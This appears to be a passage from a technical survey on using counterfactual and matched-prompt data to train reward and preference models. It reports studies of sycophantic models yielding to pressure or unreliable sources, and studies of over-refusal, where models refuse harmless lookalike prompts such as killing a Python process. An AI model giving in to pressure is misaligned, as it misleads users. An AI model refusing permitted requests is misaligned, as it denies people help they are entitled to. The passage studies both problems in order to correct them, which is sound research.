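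However, the same process can hide useful clues. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that a feature nobody edits stays the same in both versions of an example while the label changes. If workers reverse every label by inserting "not", all the other words that affect the meaning seem as irrelevant as genre. For a linear model in which reliable and misleading clues are equally strong overall, Joshi and He prove that training on edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data if the edited clues provide less than about 77 percent of the reliable signal.

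The same problem appeared in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on examples that workers had edited by inserting words was 79 percent accurate on new insertions but 55 percent accurate on edits involving negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples was 69 percent accurate on the negation edits. Training on more types of edit, with the total amount of data fixed, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

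Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. In the edited data, negation words were even more strongly associated with contradiction than in the original data. On one test designed to catch this shortcut, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 49.6 percent. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage in using edited data over a similar amount of ordinary data. More varied edits may work better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to movie reviews, which in some settings improved classifiers more than people's edits did.

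### The same two responses under two prompts

A developer can apply this idea to preference data by keeping the two responses fixed and editing the prompt. The preference-reversal dataset and RMGAP both have this form. In the painkiller example, labelers compare the detailed answer D with the brief answer C in the hospital tool (H) and again in the homework app (K). As before, the reward gaps in the two contexts differ by 3, and 100 judgments in each context are enough to show this interaction clearly.

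The two prompts should differ in only one detail. If the homework app's system prompt is also more cheerful than the hospital's, the results won't show whether the audience or the tone changed labelers' preference.

For this reason, the design should include edits that shouldn't change the answer, such as a cheerful version of the hospital prompt. If labelers still prefer D by a gap of 2, the tone doesn't explain their preference. A reward model that had learned to penalize detail after a cheerful prompt would fit these judgments badly, so training would correct it.

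Showing that a detail has no effect takes more data than detecting a large effect. With 100 judgments per version of the hospital prompt, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.44. Reducing this to 0.2 would take about 470 judgments per version.

### Several details at once

Real contexts differ in many ways. Suppose that users sometimes mention that they are adults. A nurse needs the detailed answer either way, but in the homework app it suits only the adults:

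| Context | Gap if the user mentions being an adult | Gap if not |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 2 |
| K | 2 | −1 |

Changing one detail at a time would miss this pattern. For a user who doesn't mention their age, moving from the hospital to the app lowers the gap by 3. Mentioning adulthood in the hospital has no effect. Adding these effects gives a predicted gap of −1 for an adult in the app, but the correct gap is 2, so the developer also needs judgments for adults in the app.

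A full factorial design includes every combination of the details' values. If each detail has two values, two details give four contexts, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. With 100 judgments per context, ten details would require 102,400 judgments for a single pair of responses.

A fractional factorial design includes only some of the combinations. Suppose the developer adds a third detail, whether the user writes casually or formally, which shouldn't affect the answer. There are eight combinations, and the developer collects judgments for four:

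| Context | Mentions being an adult | Writing style | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Yes | Casual | 2 |
| H | No | Formal | 2 |
| K | Yes | Formal | 2 |
| K | No | Casual | −1 |

This design is balanced in that, for example, each setting occurs equally often with each writing style. But a reward model could fit all four gaps with an incorrect rule. The rule could start from 1.25, add 0.75 each for the hospital, mentioning adulthood and formal writing, and subtract 0.75 for each of their opposites. For a child who writes formally in the app, this rule predicts a gap of 0.5 and a 62 percent chance that labelers prefer D. The correct values are −1 and 27 percent.

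With these four contexts, the developer can't distinguish an effect of writing style from a joint effect of setting and age. A fractional design therefore needs fewer judgments only because it assumes that some effects are absent. If joint effects on the gap never involve more than two details, ten details involve 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 unknown numbers instead of 1,024, so the developer needs at least 56 contexts. But this assumption would rule out an exception for a child in the app who is facing an emergency, because that exception depends on three details. Even a full factorial design covers only the details that the developer thought to include.

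### When should a model trust a source?

Yang and Yeung (2026) tested such a design with DPO in *Resist, Update, Reject*. A model answers a question using several clues, and then someone claims that the opposite answer is correct. The model should keep its answer if the person only applies pressure, change it if the person is a reliable source, and keep it if the source is no more accurate than a coin toss.

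Training against sycophancy, the tendency to give in to users, often covers only the first two cases. Its preference labels depend on whether the challenge is bare pressure or testimony with some basis, but not on whether the source is reliable. Swapping which sources are reliable while keeping the same prompts and labels therefore wouldn't change the training loss. Same-prompt comparisons could fill this gap in the data if their labels depended on reliability.

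Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on such comparisons. They varied the weight on comparisons that teach the model to change its answer. The table shows how often it acted correctly, averaged over two training runs:

| Weight on changing the answer | Resists pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
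| 0.1 | 71% | 25% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Before training | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Before training, with the rule in the prompt | 23% | 75% | 57% |

If a model followed all sources equally often, the last two columns would add up to 100 percent. They add up to 119 percent before training and between 84 and 108 percent after it. So the original model could partly distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and training removed most of that ability. Changing the weight only made the model follow sources more often or less often, whether or not they were reliable.

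### A benchmark with a threshold

Yang and Yeung then built a dataset in which the right action depends on two details. One is p, the probability that the model's first answer is correct given the clues. The other is r, the stated probability that the source is correct. After the source disagrees, the log odds of the first answer are

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[r/(1 − r)]

This is negative exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should change its answer only in that case. If a source is right 75 percent of the time, a model that was 70 percent sure should change its answer, because its original answer now has a 44 percent chance of being correct. A model that was 80 percent sure should keep its answer, which still has a 57 percent chance. The right action therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as the source's reliability.

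The training data covered four levels of p, from 0.6 to 0.9, and six levels of r, from 0.5 to 0.95, and included comparisons for the three original behaviors. After DPO, the model averaged 84 percent accuracy over three runs, up from 64 percent before training. In the original test, it now followed every reliable source, rejected every unreliable one and resisted pressure about 74 percent of the time.

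The model learned the rule only approximately. The reliability at which it switched answers should have risen from 0.6 to 0.9 as p did. Averaged over the three runs, it rose from 0.75 to 0.89, so the model kept its answer too often when its own evidence was weak. Accuracy was 66 percent for values of r that weren't in the training data. It was 81 percent when the source gave its reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43 percent when the source gave it as a count, such as 3 out of 4 cases.

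### Are matched pairs necessary?

In the main experiment, the same question could appear both with a source that the model should follow and with one that it shouldn't. To test whether this mattered, Yang and Yeung put the two kinds of source on different questions while keeping the overall mix of reliabilities and actions about the same. They also tried other ways of training:

| Method | Accuracy on the threshold benchmark |
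|---|---|
| No training | 64% |
| No training, with the rule in the system prompt | 72% |
| DPO, matched questions | 85% |
| DPO, unmatched questions | 80% |
| IPO, another preference method, matched questions | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses | 50% |

The model learned to use reliability even without matched pairs. The difference between 85 and 80 percent may be mostly due to chance, since the three runs of the main experiment ranged from 81 to 88 percent. Yang and Yeung note that preference optimization scores each comparison separately, so nothing in the loss links the two members of a matched pair. The data need to cover the relevant combinations of p and r with the right labels, but these combinations can come from different questions.

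Matching may matter more for ordinary responses than for this benchmark. Every question in the benchmark offers the same choice, to keep the answer or change it, and the sources state their reliability in a standard way, so comparisons from different questions provide information about the same interaction. But the two painkiller answers don't have such clear equivalents in a question about tax. Matching also keeps the questions the same in both groups. Without it, there must be enough randomly assigned questions for differences between the groups to average out.

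Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct responses did worse than no training. Yang and Yeung conclude that preference optimization was necessary in their experiment.

The training still covered only the kinds of context that the data varied. In another test, an independent audit reported a source's true reliability, and the source then claimed a different figure. The trained model followed the audit only 25 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the untrained model. It had learned to rely on the source's own figure because the training data had no cases in which an audit and the source conflicted.

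The main result held on newly generated questions, where accuracy was 86 percent. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 60 to 87 percent on average, though one of its three runs reached only 74 percent. Both models are small by current standards. The questions are artificial and always state the source's reliability, so the study doesn't show whether a model could learn the same rule from ordinary conversations, where people rarely say how reliable they are.

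### Reversing the instructions in a prompt

Editing prompts can also make imperfect responses more useful. Suppose a system prompt asks for exact doses in fewer than 50 words. One response gives the doses but takes 80 words, and another takes 30 words but omits the doses. Each follows one instruction and breaks the other, so a labeler who counts the instructions followed would rate them equally.

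Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, reverse whichever instructions a response breaks, so that it follows the new prompt perfectly. For example, one response might give exact doses and run to at least 50 words, while another gives no exact doses and is shorter than 50 words. The first wins if the prompt asks for exact doses and at least 50 words, and the second wins if the prompt reverses both instructions. A reward that ignored the prompt couldn't fit both comparisons.

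The method also requires a larger reward gap when the responses differ on more instructions. Each difference adds the same amount, an assumption about the prompt scale that treats all instructions as equally important.

Huang and colleagues trained models with DPO and with their method. The table gives average scores on two tests of following instructions over several turns:

| Model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, reversed prompts | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, reversed prompts |
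|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt, so it measures the use of context more directly than RewardBench does. The method did better with 5,000 comparisons than DPO did with 20,000, so the extra comparisons it produces from the same responses don't explain its gains.

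Cleaner labels may explain part of the improvement. Without reversal or further refinement, the preferred response did at least as well on every instruction in only 63 percent of pairs. In the rest, training would also reward the preferred response for breaking an instruction that the other response followed. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of removing these errors from the benefit of seeing the same responses under different prompts. Some instructions have no clear opposite, and the language model that rewrites the prompts occasionally makes mistakes.

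A related method takes two instructions with a good response to each, and uses each response as the rejected one for the other instruction. In *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) report that it improved on DPO by 2.18 percent on data like the training data and 2.83 percent on other data. Huang and colleagues point out that it needs perfect responses to both instructions, which can be hard to get.

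### Borrowing responses from other prompts

A developer can also create reversals without collecting new judgments. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new comparisons using responses to other prompts in the dataset and labels them by rule. A response written for the current prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie.

For each original comparison, the method borrows two responses from each of two other prompts. This gives eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties. Across the whole dataset, each response wins four of these comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A long answer about tax therefore wins under a question about tax and loses under one about painkillers, so its length can't explain both results.

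Many of these comparisons are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million comparisons. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model with and without the additions:

| RewardBench category | Original data | With borrowed responses |
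|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Using the reward models to choose training pairs for DPO improved policies too. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, and responses became 29 percent shorter. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this type of data effective.

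But much of this gain may come from removing a bias toward length. A method that only separates length from quality achieved about three-quarters of the improvement, with a win rate of 48.3 percent. Leaving out the ties made little difference, with a win rate of 51.7 percent.

Borrowed responses mainly teach a reward model to check whether a response is about the right subject. They would do little to help it rank D and C, since both are about painkillers. The rule can also give wrong labels when two prompts are very similar. If two nurses ask the same question in different words, the better of their two answers would be labeled worse whenever it appeared under the other nurse's prompt.

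### Safe and unsafe prompts that look alike

A refusal is one response that recurs under many prompts, and whether it is right depends on the prompt. Safety training often pairs dangerous requests with refusals but includes few harmless requests that use similar words, so the model can learn to refuse because of the words.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced this problem by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to resist most toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The two refusal rates rose together during training. Lu and colleagues explain that training on one prompt affects the response to another in proportion to how similarly the model processes them, and that the models processed the toxic and harmless prompts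 very similarly.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with contrast sets. It has 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts made from them with minimal edits, such as how to kill a person. The test needs both kinds because a model could get a perfect score on the unsafe prompts by always refusing, or on the safe ones by always complying.

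*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused about 4 percent of the safe prompts and 81 percent of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused about 27 and 91 percent. Qwen2-VL, the more cautious model, therefore did better on one part of the test and worse on the other, as in the experiment on trusting sources. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which used the original XSTest prompts, reports that training with a fixed refusal message led to refusals on 9.2 percent of the safe prompts and 76.0 percent of the unsafe ones.

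The most direct remedy is to add harmless lookalike prompts with helpful answers to the training data. Lu and colleagues instead add a stage before safety training that makes the model's internal representations of toxic and harmless prompts less similar. They report that this reduces unnecessary refusals while preserving safety. The toxic and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so this method doesn't need matched pairs either. However, they trained on all 250 safe XSTest prompts, so the XSTest results don't show how well the method works on new prompts. They also evaluated it on four other benchmarks.

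Edits of different sizes could show how far a learned refusal spreads. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) rewrites refusal-triggering text at three levels. The first keeps the meaning, the second may drop one element, such as a person or an action, and the third may drop several.

Earlier turns sometimes make a request safe. Yuan and colleagues wrote 600 prompts that are safe within a scenario, such as a game or an ethics course, but often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60 percent on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70 percent. After the first prompt, though, the models received only the latest prompt and up to four of their own previous responses, so some refusals may have happened because the scenario was no longer in the context.

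### Can a written rule replace such data?

Instead of collecting comparisons, a developer could state the rule in the system prompt. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, this raised accuracy on the threshold benchmark from 64 to 72 percent, well below the 80 to 86 percent that preference training achieved. The model also sometimes became less likely to change its answer as the source became more reliable. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced accuracy to 46 percent.

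Safety instructions in system prompts have had similarly mixed results. Röttger and colleagues found that a safety prompt made a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model less willing to answer unsafe questions but also raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8 to 9.6 percent. Removing the original system prompt from Llama 2 reduced its full refusals of safe prompts from 38 to 14 percent. These models are small or several years old, and current frontier models may apply written rules more reliably.

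A developer can also use a written rule to label the comparisons, as *From Constitutions to Control* does with Claude's constitution. Yang and Yeung's rule, to change the answer only if r is greater than p, likewise determined the correct action throughout their benchmark. These labels take little effort to produce, so a developer can cover many more contexts, but still has to choose them. If every source in the training prompts were reliable, the preferred response would always follow the source, and the model couldn't learn from the comparisons when to reject one.

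A rule, like a set of edits, can leave out a detail that matters. Yang and Yeung's rule doesn't specify whether r should be the source's own claim or the result of an audit, and the trained model got this distinction wrong.
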